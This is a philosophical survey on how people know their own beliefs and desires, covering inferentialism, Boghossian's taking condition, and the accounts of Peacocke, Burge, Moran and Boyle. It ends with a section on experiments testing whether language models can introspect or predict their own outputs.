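Cassam replies in *Self-Knowledge and Inference* that this is a passing thought, whereas his inferentialism is about standing attitudes. You might know without inference that you just had a thought about composers and still need evidence to find out whether you like opera. Cassam also denies that the example refutes Ryle. This seems right, because Ryle counted inner speech as evidence, so if the thought came to you in words, you had evidence of it as soon as you had it. Carruthers can say the same, although he thinks people have to interpret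 even their passing thoughts. So the example refutes only someone who accepts no evidence except outward behaviour.

Boghossian thinks it generalises. Whatever evidence an inferentialist says a person needs, we should be able to describe a case in which she knows what she thinks without knowing about that evidence. But even if this is true, it doesn't follow that she could do without evidence altogether. Luis can learn that it is raining by looking at the pavement, hearing the gutters or checking the forecast. He could do without any one of these, but he still needs some evidence. Similarly, Katherine could know that she wants another child without ever having envied her acquaintance, as long as she had noticed enough other things.

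Boghossian also argues more directly that the norms for self-ascriptions don't require evidence. If he is right, he hardly needs the example. But the claim is more plausible for some attitudes than for others. It would be odd to ask Nora how she knows that she believes Sacramento is the capital, but Melissa could naturally ask Katherine how she knows that she wants another child, and Katherine would have plenty to tell her.

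### Psychological and epistemic immediacy

Cassam points out that philosophers may mean two things when they call knowledge inferential. They may mean that a process of inferring produced it or, following James Pryor, that the person's justification comes partly from her having justification to believe other things that support it. We can call knowledge psychologically immediate if no inferring takes place, and epistemically immediate if its justification doesn't rest on the justification for other claims.

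One of Cassam's own cases shows that someone can answer without inferring anything and still lack epistemically immediate knowledge. Suppose Katherine worked out last week that she wants another child. When a friend asks her about it today, she remembers and says yes straight away. But she is remembering what she wanted last week, and she might have changed her mind since. Her answer is justified only if it is reasonable for her to assume that she hasn't. Normally it is, but if she has just spent four nights awake with a sick toddler, she may have to ask herself again. Her knowledge depends on that assumption, so it isn't epistemically immediate, even if she inferred nothing when she answered.

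Experience is poor evidence for either kind of immediacy. At most, it shows Nora that she isn't aware of inferring anything, and Cassam says that inferences can be unconscious. He makes the same point about perception. If there were strong theoretical grounds for thinking that seeing involves inference, the fact that people don't notice themselves inferring when they look at a cup wouldn't refute that view. The choice blindness experiments also suggest that people can't always tell when they are interpreting themselves. Even if Nora could be sure that she had made no inference, her justification might still depend on other claims, as Katherine's answer to her friend shows.

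The better evidence for epistemic immediacy is that there are so few ways to challenge Nora. If her justification rested on other claims, someone could question those claims, as Katherine's friend could by saying, "That was last week." It is hard to think of a similar challenge to Nora. A friend might suggest that she only judges that Sacramento is the capital and doesn't believe it, but without special background, such as Luis's strange budgeting, Nora would be right to find this baffling.

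Nora's knowledge of her belief could be epistemically immediate even if she has a reason for ascribing the belief to herself. Nico Silins thinks that consciously judging that something is true gives a person justification for ascribing the belief to herself, much as seeing a cup gives her justification for believing that it is there. Gregory (2024), in *Speaking Sense*, revises this proposal. Cameron tells his friend Candice that her explanation of a weather system is interesting, and saying so feels different to him depending on whether he means it. According to Gregory, the feeling of sincerity immediately justifies Cameron in ascribing to himself a belief in whatever he has just said, though he may have to interpret his words to know what he said. If so, self-knowledge can be immediate about the attitude and interpretive about the content. For Nichols and Stich's monitor, by contrast,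 the content was easier to identify than the attitude. Gregory admits that only introspection supports his claim about the feeling, and Nora may not notice any such feeling when she tells a tourist about Sacramento.

### What makes an implicit inference an inference

Inferentialists usually answer the immediacy objection by saying that people infer too quickly to notice. This leads to a dilemma. If the inference is conscious, it doesn't occur in most cases, and the person must already know its premises, which brings back the regress. If it is implicit, inferentialists have to explain what makes it an inference rather than just one mental state causing another.

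Not every train of thought is an inference. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, imagines a man like a Woody Allen character who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think "But there is so much suffering in the world." The first thought causes the second because of what the two thoughts are about. But he doesn't believe there is suffering on the basis that he is having fun, and it would be silly to criticise him for drawing a bad conclusion.

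Boghossian (2014) had already proposed a condition that he thought such cases fail to meet. On this "taking condition", a person infers something only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion for that reason. In the later paper he supports the condition by arguing that inference matters to the theory of knowledge because someone who infers makes her premises her reason for the conclusion, so we can assess that reason as good or bad and hold her responsible for how well she reasons. He then considers the various things people call inference.

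| What people call inference | Example | Is it inference in Boghossian's sense? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit reasoning | Luis considers that it rained last night, asks himself what follows, and concludes that the streets are wet | Yes |
| Quick inference by an adult | Luis thinks that it rained and at once thinks that the streets are wet | Yes, because he tacitly takes the rain to support his conclusion |
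| Inference by a child | Jack sees Jill's bicycle against a tree and thinks she must be hiding behind a different one | Yes |
| Information processing in an animal | A plover stops feigning a broken wing in front of an intruder that has proved harmless | Probably not, because the bird couldn't have chosen to do otherwise |
| Processing in the visual system | The brain constructs a three-dimensional scene | No, because the person has no rational control over it |
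| Computation by a machine | A calculator adds two numbers | No, because we don't hold the machine responsible |

The implicit inferences that Cassam attributes to Nora would have to belong in the second row. Boghossian grants that nothing in a quick inference feels like taking one thing to support another, but he argues that people are often guided by states they aren't conscious of. Someone learning to use an iPhone, for example, follows explicit instructions. A year later she unlocks it while thinking about something else, but if it doesn't respond, she can recall the steps and check whether she followed them. Boghossian also observes that even after a quick inference it is appropriate to say "so", as in "It rained last night, so the streets are wet". The word seems to show that the speaker takes the rain to support her conclusion.

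These two observations suggest tests for implicit inferences about oneself. Katherine passes both. She can say, "I keep thinking about babies, so I suppose I want another one", and if Melissa tells her that she has misread herself, she can reconsider what she relied on. Nora does much worse. "I judge that Sacramento is the capital, so I believe it is" would be an odd thing to say outside philosophy, and if she were wrong about her belief, it isn't clear what step she would reconsider. Having her start from the fact about Sacramento, as Byrne's schema does, doesn't help. If the taking condition is correct, Boyle's objection to the schema succeeds, because she can't take that fact to support a claim about her own mind.

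So if the taking condition applies to implicit inference, Nora has to grasp evidence about herself, which she doesn't seem to do. If it doesn't apply, her self-ascription may just be the output of a reliable process, and she has no reason for it. Inferentialism would then be a version of the no-reasons account that Cassam meant it to replace.

### Whether the taking condition is true

Inferentialists could escape the dilemma if inference didn't require taking. Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the condition can't explain all the knowledge people ordinarily think they have by inference, and that we can understand inference without it. One worry about the condition is that small children draw inferences before they can think about whether one thing supports another. Boghossian replies that the idea of one thing following from another is quite simple and that children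 probably acquire it by three or four, though he admits that he doesn't know the empirical literature.

Another worry is that the condition leads to regresses of its own. If Luis had to infer that the rain supports his conclusion, that inference would require a further taking, and so on. And if taking the rain to support the conclusion is different from drawing the conclusion, he might seem to need a second inference to get from the taking to the conclusion. Boghossian answers that the most basic takings are intuitions, as when someone simply sees that a conclusion must be true if the premises are. He compares their effect to that of a tennis player's intention to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left. The intention guides the player's stroke without his reasoning from it.

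The appeal to intuition works better for logic than for self-knowledge. It is hard to believe that anyone could know by intuition that lingering over the memory of a newborn is a sign of wanting another child. Katherine presumably learned this from experience, perhaps partly from other people's experience. Boghossian allows that some takings derive from others, so an inferentialist can still use his answer to the regress, but only by explaining where people get their implicit theory of mind.

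Mark Richard offers a different account. Suppose the light won't go on and it occurs to Luis that he probably pulled out a wire while changing the bulb. According to Richard, some mechanism that Luis doesn't observe produced this conclusion, and he is responsible for it because it is up to him whether to keep it. We could say the same of Katherine if the words "I want another child" simply came to her and she decided that they were right. Boghossian objects that to decide whether to keep the conclusion, she has to consider whether anything supports it, which is explicit reasoning. At best, Richard's account would show that she is responsible for her conclusion, but not that she reasoned her way to it.

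There may also be a condition on inference that is weaker than Boghossian's but requires more than a reliable process. We could say that someone has inferred a conclusion if she would give it up on learning that her evidence was misleading, whether or not she ever thought of it as evidence. This would include small children and exclude the man who thinks about suffering. But it doesn't support the claim that Nora infers that she believes Sacramento is the capital. She would no doubt give up her belief about Sacramento if she found that her schoolbooks were wrong, but we are trying to explain how she knows that she has that belief.

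The taking condition, if true, might also make inference presuppose self-knowledge. Suppose that to infer that the streets are wet, Luis must take *his belief* that it rained to support *his believing* that they are. Winokur (2021), in *Inference and Self-Knowledge*, calls this the robust view of what people take to be the case. On this view, Luis has to know what he believes before he can infer anything. If that knowledge also has to come from inference, as an inferential account says, the regress returns without any assumption about internalism. On the minimal view, Luis needs to think only about the rain and the streets. Winokur argues that the reasons for accepting the taking condition don't require the robust view, and Luis's inference does seem to be about the weather rather than his beliefs.

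Jenkins (2018), in *How inference isn't blind*, makes inference depend on self-knowledge in another way. He thinks that someone who infers must believe that her conclusion follows, but he denies that this belief has to cause the inference. On his view, whether an act is an inference depends on whether the person is aware, as she performs it, that she is inferring. Jenkins is discussing conscious inference, so he leaves open whether an unconscious process could produce self-knowledge. But if he is right, conscious inference can't explain all self-knowledge, because anyone who consciously infers already knows something about what she is doing. Cassam could accept this, since he allows that people may know their mental events, as opposed to their standing attitudes, without inference.

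### Replies from Cassam, Carruthers and Winokur

Cassam accepts something much like the taking condition, since on his account a person infers an attitude only because she takes her evidence to be evidence of it. He thinks critics overestimate what this requires, because many inferences are fast and effortless. He also thinks his view gives a simpler account of how we know our desires, because it implies that people who just know what they want use the same method as people who have to work it out.

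Boghossian's second row supports Cassam's general point, since inferences can clearly be quick, but it doesn't settle whether Nora's self-ascription is a quick inference. Cassam says that the case for an unnoticed inference may itself be an inference to the best explanation. That argument has some force for Katherine's easier desires, because we know that she uses the method when the question is hard. We have no hard version of Nora's question to compare with the easy one. The best explanation of how she answers the tourist may be that she has a monitor, or that she has little to find out.

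Carruthers can accept the other side of the dilemma. On his definition, quoted in Wilkinson (2021), a process is interpretative if it uses information about a person's circumstances, behaviour and recent mental life, the same kind of information we need to attribute mental states to other people. The definition doesn't require the person to take this information as support for anything, and as an externalist about justification Carruthers needs only that the process be reliable. He can therefore grant that by Boghossian's standards Nora hasn't inferred anything, any more than she infers the shape of a cup.

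Carruthers then faces the objections to reliabilism, including the question of why Nora is better off than Amanda the clairvoyant. But his theory still differs from the scanner theory. A system that interprets evidence should make mistakes when the evidence is misleading, whereas a monitor that copies beliefs should make mistakes when the copying fails. Psychologists can look for either pattern, so it is more useful to ask what information the process uses than whether to call it inference.

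In 2023 Winokur tried to use unconscious inference to defend inferentialism. Cassam had conceded that if people infer both their own attitudes and other people's, there is no deep difference between the two kinds of knowledge. Winokur suggested that the inferences themselves may differ. People's ordinary self-knowledge might come from subpersonal inferences, which happen in them without their doing anything, while their knowledge of other minds normally comes from perception or from inferences they make themselves. Access to one's own mind would then be peculiar even though it was inferential. This difference would also explain why we expect Nora to be able to say how she knows what Luis thinks, but not how she knows what she herself thinks.

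One difficulty is that people also understand each other without apparent effort, as Nora does when Luis complains about his job. Winokur can reply that Nora could still support her conclusion by repeating what Luis said, and that we might doubt her if she couldn't, even if she had simply heard the dislike in his voice. This seems to be a real difference from self-knowledge. But Winokur makes inferentialism compatible with peculiar access by placing the inference at a subpersonal level, where Nora has no reasons. Boghossian excludes such inferences because the person isn't responsible for them, and a defender of the monitoring mechanism could explain the difference just as well.

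His proposal also has an odd result for Katherine. She thinks hard about her feelings and can tell Melissa exactly what she is relying on, so she makes the inference herself and, on Winokur's view, doesn't know her desire in the peculiar way. That may be correct. The proposal does less to explain privileged access, because nothing guarantees that subpersonal inferences are more accurate than deliberate ones, though they might be if reflection often misleads people, as it seems to have done when Kate accepted her therapist's theory about her mother.

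### Why desire fits inference better than belief

Lynch (2021), in *Being self-deceived about one's own mental state*, gives a reason to think that some ordinary self-knowledge depends on evidence. In Tolstoy's novel, Anna Karenina sincerely believes that Vronsky's attentions displease her. She feels delight whenever she sees him, but she doesn't recognise it as love until he fails to appear at a party and she is disappointed. She feels her love constantly but misinterprets it, so it isn't hidden from her as a repressed wish might be. Lynch argues that people deceive themselves by mishandling evidence, for example by ignoring it or explaining it away. If Anna could deceive herself in this way about an attitude she was aware of, she must have needed evidence to know that she had it.

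This argument is better than the general one from error, because a dusty thermostat can be wrong about the temperature without having any evidence but can't deceive itself. Opponents could reply that self-deception makes people depend on evidence they wouldn't otherwise need, but that is harder to believe of Anna, whose feelings are strong and conscious throughout.

Lynch explains why we need inference to know our loves and desires but not some of our other states. Wanting something involves longing, excitement, disappointment, envy and relief, depending on what happens, and no one of these is the whole of the desire. He compares knowing what one wants to seeing a dog's tail sticking out from behind a wall. You immediately think there's a dog, but this goes beyond what you can see, since the tail might have no dog attached. You infer the whole dog from a part of it, rather than a hidden cause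 from its effect. Similarly, when Katherine feels a longing for another child, she is aware of part of her desire.

So inferred knowledge can be direct in the sense that it needn't go by way of some other object. This makes the immediacy objection less persuasive for desire, because Katherine may feel aware of the desire itself and still have inferred that she has it. The dog example is less useful as a test for inference, because we would also be surprised if a tomato on the table turned out to be wax, and most philosophers don't think we infer the presence of ordinary tomatoes.

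For desire, then, the first half of the dilemma is the weaker one. People sometimes consciously infer what they want, and they can know the feelings and passing thoughts they start from without already knowing their conclusion. When the inference is quick, their readiness to say "so" and to reconsider their evidence makes it plausible that they take that evidence to support their conclusion. Wanting a beer is a harder case. Cassam replies to Lawlor that even if you can't want a beer without knowing it, this doesn't explain *how* you know, and you might still be inferring it from your thirst. His reply leaves open the possibility of inference in such cases but gives no positive reason to think it occurs.

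For belief, the first half of the dilemma is hard to answer. Lynch says that belief isn't associated with particular feelings as love and desire are, and he doesn't claim that his account covers belief. Nora isn't aware of any inference, and her only premise seems to be a judgement barely distinct from the belief she is supposed to infer from it. An implicit inference that met the taking condition would have the same premise. The dilemma is weakest at its last step, which treats reliabilism without reasons as a defeat. Carruthers can accept that result, but Cassam can't unless he gives up his view that Nora knows her beliefs through evidence she can assess.

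Some beliefs are more like Katherine's desire. If Luis notices how he has been budgeting, he can say, "I've been planning as if the money were gone, so I suppose I don't really believe he'll pay." The "so" isn't odd there, and he could tell a friend what his evidence is.

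## Proposals that reject the three-way choice

Nora judges that Sacramento is the capital, but she doesn't seem to infer from this that she believes it. Still, it would be odd if the judgement had nothing to do with how she knows what she believes. Peacocke thinks the judgement is her reason for the self-ascription, although she neither observes it nor uses it as a premise. If he is right, Boghossian's list of options is incomplete. According to the lecture notes *Peacocke on self-knowledge, consciousness, and concept-possession*, Peacocke called the choice between introspection, inference and no reasons a "spurious trilemma". People who see that one option fails feel pushed towards another of the three, when they should look for a fourth.

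Other philosophers reject the three-way choice because they think it treats people as spectators of their own minds. In their view, we know our beliefs in a special way because beliefs, unlike itches, are up to us.

### A judgement as a reason

When the tourist asks Nora what she believes, she remembers that Sacramento is the capital and consciously judges that it is. On Peacocke's view, this judgement gives her a reason to think that she believes it, even if she isn't separately aware of making the judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to an itch, which gives Luis a reason to scratch even if he doesn't first notice the itch and work out that scratching would help. Peacocke thinks Nora's step from the judgement to the belief about herself is rational because judging is the basic way of forming a belief, and anyone who has the concept of belief grasps this at least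 implicitly. In 2012 Sarah Paul gave a similar account of intentions, with deciding in the place of judging.

The itch example is weak evidence, because scratching can't be true or false, and Luis can scratch without classifying what he feels. Peacocke's example of pain is better. Being in pain can give Luis a reason to judge that he is in pain. It can't do so by first giving him a belief to reason from, because that belief would have to be that he is in pain, which is already the conclusion. So at least one kind of conscious state can support a self-ascription without supplying a premise.

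But Luis's judgement is about the pain itself, whereas Nora's self-ascription is about a standing belief, and her conscious judgement doesn't guarantee that she has that belief. Peacocke himself describes someone who judges, for excellent reasons, that foreign degrees are as good as those from her own country, but whose hiring decisions show that she doesn't really believe it. In *Knowing What You Believe*, Cassam (2011) concludes that judging something only makes it likely that one believes it, and that this is just what makes the judgement evidence of the belief. He is arguing against Moran, but if he is right, Peacocke's account also looks like inference.

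Peacocke can reply that a visual experience of a cup doesn't guarantee that there is a cup, yet people don't infer from the experience that there is one. He and Cassam disagree about whether Nora's judgement supports her self-ascription as an experience would, or as the droppings on the farm track supported her belief about the pig. The comparison with experience seems better, since "I judge that Sacramento is the capital, so I believe it is" sounds so strange. If it is better, there is a fourth option besides observation, reliability without reasons, and inference.

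Silins argued in 2020 that judgements must give people reasons of this kind. It is clearly irrational to judge "It's snowing, but I don't believe that it is". He says that Nora could rationally judge this if judging that it is snowing gave her no justification for thinking she believes it. The argument has some force, but it shows only that Nora has a justification available. She might still know what she believes in some other way.

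Peacocke also explains why nobody seems to be self-blind. The lecture notes compare the concept of belief with the concept of "and". Someone who didn't find it obvious that "it is cold and wet" implies "it is cold" wouldn't understand "and". Similarly, Peacocke thinks that someone lacks the concept of belief if she consciously judges that it is cold but feels no inclination to say that she believes it. Unlike Shoemaker, he can say this without claiming that every belief includes a second belief about itself.

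However, the account doesn't cover everything. Nora may tell the tourist "Yes, I believe so" without first making a conscious judgement, and Peacocke then has to find another reason for her to say it. Desires are a bigger problem, because nothing seems to relate to wanting the way judging relates to believing. Katherine might judge that having another child would be good, but that isn't the basic way to form a desire, and she could make the judgement without wanting another child.

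### Whether a thought shows that it is a judgement

Suppose the words "He'll pay me back" go through Luis's mind. They could express a judgement about his brother or just a wish. Annalisa Coliva argued in 2008, using the example "things will look up", that what it is like to have a conscious thought doesn't show whether it is a judgement or a wish. If she is right, the thought isn't accessible to Luis in the way required to give him a reason to ascribe a belief to himself.

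Conor McHugh replied in 2012 that judging has a characteristic feel, which is present when people have ordinary self-knowledge. This reply allows for cases like Luis's, in which someone badly wants a thing to be true and can't tell whether he is judging or hoping. It is also a weaker claim than Pitt's, because only the attitude needs a feel of its own, not every content. Judging that things will look up probably does feel different from wishing that they would, but such a feeling is harder to find in Nora's judgement about Sacramento.

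Even if the feeling exists, McHugh has to explain what Nora does with it. If she notices it and concludes that she is judging, she is observing herself or making an inference. Peacocke's comparison with perception suggests another answer. People come to believe that a cup is there when they see one but not when they merely imagine one, and they don't have to think about which they are doing. Nora could be sensitive in the same way to the difference between judging and wishing, without using it as a premise.

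McHugh (2008), in *Self-Knowledge in Consciousness*, had already developed a similar account for conscious episodes, leaving aside standing beliefs and desires. He separates how someone knows the content of her state from how she knows its type. He holds that the distinctive features of judging help to make it rational for her to ascribe a judgement to herself, but are not reasons she has. This seems to answer Coliva, because Nora no longer has to recognise her judgement by how it feels. The drawback is that when she says "I judge" rather than "I wish", she is right partly because of something she can't cite, as she would be if she had a monitoring mechanism. An internalist who liked Peacocke's account because it gave Nora a reason may be disappointed.

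Stoljar's recent work, including a book published in 2026, suggests that a person doesn't need evidence about herself to know her own mind. Someone who finds that two of her beliefs conflict can rationally give one up without such evidence, because avoiding contradictions is part of being rational. For Stoljar, a rational person also follows a principle that takes her from a conscious state to the belief that she is in it. He can therefore set aside Coliva's question about how Luis knows that his thought is a judgement. But Luis follows the principle only if he ascribes judgements to himself when he judges and wishes when he wishes, and something in him has to make that happen. In Boghossian's terms, Stoljar treats self-knowledge as based on nothing, but he also explains why it is rational.

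### Burge on critical reasoning

Burge's self-verifying judgements covered only current thoughts, but in 1996 he gave an argument that also covers standing beliefs. People who reason critically ought, for example, to fit their beliefs to their evidence and avoid contradicting themselves. To do this, they have to rely on judgements about what they believe. Burge concludes that they are entitled to those judgements, meaning they may rely on them without having to produce evidence.

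Suppose Nora learns that a guidebook she once relied on is full of mistakes. She ought to reconsider the beliefs she holds because of it, and to do that she needs to know which beliefs these are. If she had no right to trust her own judgment about which beliefs these are, it would be unfair to blame her for not correcting them.

Cassam doubts that critical reasoning always requires this, and Gertler, in *Critical notice of Quassim Cassam, Self-Knowledge for Humans*, thinks he is "entirely right". Cassam borrows an example from Peacocke in which someone reflects on her evidence and changes her mind without thinking about her belief as such. Luis does this when he thinks, "The bank is open. No, it's a holiday, so it must be shut." Nora's case is harder to describe this way, so Burge may be right about some critical reasoning. But he needs a claim about critical reasoners in general.

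Having to rely on something also doesn't make it reliable. A night watchman has a duty to report intruders and must rely on his eyes to do it, but the duty doesn't improve his eyesight. Burge can answer that people wouldn't have these obligations if they were generally unable to meet them. That seems right, but then the argument shows only that people generally know what they believe. Boghossian never doubted this, and was asking how they know it. So Burge's proposal is best understood as a defence of the third option, on which Nora has no evidence for her self-ascription and doesn't need any.

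### Moran on making up one's mind

Moran thinks that "Do I believe that p?" can be a theoretical or a deliberative question. Kate treats it as theoretical when she asks her therapist whether she trusts her mother, because she wants to discover a fact about herself. Luis treats it as deliberative when someone asks whether he believes that the city's new stadium will pay for itself. He looks at the figures, decides that it won't, and knows what he believes because he has just made up his mind.

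Making up one's mind needn't take any time. Golob, in *Self-Knowledge, Transparency and Self-Authorship*, points out that someone can just take an obvious fact to be so, as Nora does with Sacramento. Golob also defends Moran against Baron Reed's case of Penny, who once wrote a book defending a view she can no longer recall. When a colleague asks what she believes, she looks it up. She seems to learn what she believes the way anyone else might, without asking herself what is true. Golob replies that the view in the book isn't her belief unless it looks true to her now. If it does, she is using the book as evidence about its subject, as Moran would expect.

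But Luis was looking at figures about a stadium, so he needs some right to treat the result as an answer to a question about himself. Moran answers that Luis may assume that what he believes depends on the conclusion he reaches. Everyone who reasons assumes this, since there would be little point in working out whether the stadium will pay if the result made no difference to what they thought.

Cassam calls this the linking assumption and argues that it turns Moran's account into a form of inferentialism. Luis's justification for his self-ascription comes partly from his justification for the assumption, so his knowledge isn't epistemically immediate. It isn't psychologically immediate either if he reached it by conscious reasoning. One could reply that the assumption is only a background condition of reasoning, not a premise. Cassam answers that the assumption was supposed to help *Luis*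 understand that he can answer one question by answering the other, and it can't do that if he has no idea of it. Lucy O'Brien objected in 2003 that if Luis must recognise the connection, he needs a reflective understanding of deliberation that ordinary self-ascriptions don't seem to require.

Moran could stop requiring that Luis find the connection intelligible, and say that Luis, as a reasoner, is simply entitled to rely on it. That would answer both objections, but it would make Moran's account much like Burge's. As Golob notes, Moran also hasn't explained how Luis gets from a verdict about the stadium to a thought about *himself*. This difficulty is easy to miss because the question "Do you believe it?" is already about Luis.

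### Making something and knowing about it

Golob suggests that judging is a way of acting on oneself. When a person judges that something is so, and nothing interferes, the judgement causes her to believe it, and she can know that she believes it because she brought the belief about. Old habits sometimes interfere. For example, someone who has kept his keys by the door for years may judge that they are now upstairs without yet believing it.

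But a person can make something without knowing much about it. In an example of Cassam's, a souvenir maker made the windows on a souvenir but may have miscounted them. Being responsible for how many windows there are doesn't give the maker knowledge of the number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem for agency accounts in general. When someone knows where his dog is, his belief usually depends on where the dog is. Agency accounts instead emphasise that what is known depends on the knower, and they still have to explain how he knows it.

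The comparison is unfair to Moran in one respect. The souvenir maker could add windows without having a total in mind, but Luis can't conclude that the stadium will lose money without having that thought. So he probably isn't wrong about what he has concluded, though he could still be wrong about whether he believes it. He has concluded many times that his brother will repay him, yet he keeps budgeting as if the money were gone. To know that a conclusion has become a standing belief, he needs either evidence that it has or a reliable connection between his judgements and his beliefs, and agency was supposed to replace both of those options.

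Desires fit the proposal even less well. If Melissa learned what she wants by deciding what is best, she would conclude that she doesn't want the cigarette she is craving. Gertler takes Cassam's arguments to show that people can't generally use Moran's method even to know that they want a vodka martini. Moran could reply that a craving is something Melissa undergoes, like an itch, and that his account is about attitudes that respond to reasons. This restriction is reasonable, but it excludes many of the desires that people know most easily.

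Victoria McGeer's version doesn't require desires to follow reasons. In her view, someone who says "I want to go to the beach" commits herself to acting accordingly, for instance by going when she gets the chance. People are good at predicting what they will do partly because they can make their predictions come true. McGeer's view may be right about some desires, and it might help Katherine if she is still making up her mind. But when Melissa tells a friend "I want a cigarette", she may be asking the friend to hide the packet. In that case what she says is true, even though she isn't committing herself to smoking.

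Léa Salje's 2025 account of putting thoughts into words suggests that Katherine may be both creating a new thought and finding out about one she already had. Salje holds that some thoughts first occur to people in a form they can't grasp as a definite proposition. When a person tries to express such a thought, she interprets it and creates a new thought that she can grasp. In doing so, she comes to understand the first thought and to know the new one. Katherine might try "I miss having a baby in the house", feel that it isn't quite right, and settle on "I want another child". She can hardly be mistaken about which thought she has just put into words. But her words may misrepresent the thought she started with, and she still depends on interpretation to understand that thought.

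### Boyle on implicit awareness

Boyle thinks Moran's problem arises because we imagine Luis starting out unaware of his own belief. In work published in 2019 and 2024, he argues that a person who consciously believes something is already implicitly aware of believing it. Judging that the stadium will lose money means treating the question as closed. If Luis were unaware that he had closed it, it would still be open for him, and he would go on deliberating. When he later says "I believe it will lose money", he is reflecting on something he was already aware of.

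Roessler, in *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, illustrates the idea with a variation on an example of Sartre's. Someone asks why you are fiddling with your cigarettes, and you say at once that you are counting them. Until then you were thinking about the cigarettes, not yourself, but it seems wrong to say that you have only just found out what you were doing. Boyle makes a similar claim about belief. Unlike Shoemaker, he doesn't treat the implicit awareness as a second belief. For him, being aware of one's belief and seeing the world as a believer does are "two aspects of the same awareness".

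If this is correct, Boghossian's question is misleading, because Nora never moves from ignorance to knowledge. But Boyle also holds that someone can have this awareness without the concept of belief, as young children presumably do. Roessler argues that this creates a dilemma. A child who lacks the concept can't know *that* she believes the dog is outside. If her awareness amounts to that knowledge, Boyle has to explain how she could have it without the concept. If it is something more primitive, an adult can use it as a basis for learning what she believes, which answers the question "How do you know?" Boyle even says that the awareness justifies the self-ascription. On this second reading, his view would be close to the idea, associated with Russell, that we are simply acquainted with some of our mental states.

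Golob worries that being aware that one has settled a question is too similar to being aware that one believes the answer. If so, Boyle has assumed what he set out to explain. Golob also asks how such awareness could be mistaken. The person who hires graduates has, as far as she can tell, settled the question about foreign degrees. According to Golob, Boyle responds that she either changed her mind later or never really judged the degrees to be equal. Golob finds this unattractive because she might make the judgement and act against it at the same time, as Luis seems to do.

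Boyle describes desires, too, as answers to questions. This may fit Katherine, who is asking herself a question she hasn't yet answered. It fits Melissa less well, because she has answered the question of whether to have a cigarette and still craves one. Boyle would need to find another question that the craving answers, perhaps whether a cigarette would be pleasant, but Melissa could answer yes to that on a day when she didn't want one.

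Roessler prefers a more modest version of the view, on which being implicitly aware of a belief just means being able to ascribe it to oneself without having to find out whether one has it. He thinks this ability comes with being fully able to judge. Someone who can judge competently must be able to say how she knows something, and to recognise when the right answer is "I don't know". Her self-ascription has no basis, and she is justified in making it simply because she knows it to be true. This account avoids the dilemma because it doesn't treat implicit awareness as evidence. It also accepts that Nora knows her belief on the basis of nothing, and explains this by what a person must be able to do to have beliefs at all. It doesn't explain how Nora's mind produces the right answer when the tourist asks, and a monitoring mechanism might be part of that explanation.

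## Tests of whether language models have access to their own states

Researchers can directly change a state inside a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and see whether the model's reports about that state change too. Nobody can do this with Nora's belief about Sacramento, so language models let researchers test some ideas about self-knowledge that are hard to test on people. However, the states they study are usually much simpler than beliefs or desires.

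A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each possible next token is. It does this in a series of stages called layers. Each layer has a long list of numbers for every token, and the next layer calculates new numbers from them. These numbers are the model's internal activations. They don't appear in the text the model produces, but researchers can record them and change them while the model is running.

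### Correct reports that an outsider could match

A model can describe itself correctly without any access to its activations. GPT-4o can state that it is GPT-4o, but it probably got this from its training or its instructions. Models also learn from human writing about inner life, so a model's fluent description of its internal states is weak evidence that it has access to them. Researchers therefore ask whether an outsider with the same evidence could have given the same report.

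Researchers disagree about whether a model can detect its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. In 2025 Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could correctly identify its temperature after writing a sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a reply by Song and others. They found that, whatever the setting was, the model generally reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence. It was also no more accurate than a different model that inferred the temperature from the same request and sentence.

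The first model's report may still be true, and the temperature may have helped to cause it by affecting the sentence. But the model arrives at the report by reading what it wrote, as Luis would. This is the kind of inference people attribute to Ryle, with the model's own output as the evidence. According to Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Song and others count a report as introspective only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

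Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in an experiment by Ji-An and others that seemed to test directly whether a model has access to its activations. Ji-An and others sorted sentences about everyday actions into two groups according to the activations they produced in a model. They then showed the model some sentences with their group labels and had it label new ones, which it did much better than chance. But Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input words alone, and these did at least as well. When they redrew the groups so that the labels were no longer related to the sentences' meanings, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label. So the model had probably worked out what the sentences in each group had in common, which anyone can do by reading them.

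### Whether a model predicts itself best

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can predict their own responses, and includes an outside observer in the experiment. Suppose a model continues "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". In a separate session, the researchers ask the model what the second character of its response to those words would be. The right answer is "u", and the model has to give it without writing out any reasoning first. The researchers also ask whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the option that makes more money.

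Models were poor at this until the researchers fine-tuned each one (trained it further) on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on kinds of prompt that neither had trained on. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, both from 2024.

| Model making the prediction | Accuracy about Llama 70B | Accuracy about GPT-4o |
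| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicts its own behaviour better than the other model does, so the difference can't be due to one model being better at such questions. More training doesn't seem to remove the difference, since GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a different model, without training it on any questions about its new behaviour. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

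They suggest, but did not test, that the model simulates itself. It starts to work out how it would continue the sentence about the mountain, as it normally would, and then picks out the second character. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, since a model can't compose a whole story before producing its first word.

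Self-simulation closely resembles how Evans answers a question about his beliefs. The model answers a question about itself by considering mountains, and no part of it needs to scan another part. The model's access is peculiar for the reason Byrne gives in Nora's case. GPT-4o can complete the sentence too, but it gets its own completion, which may differ from Llama's. So the result is consistent with bare reliability, or with inference if Byrne is right to call such a step an inference, and it doesn't require detection.

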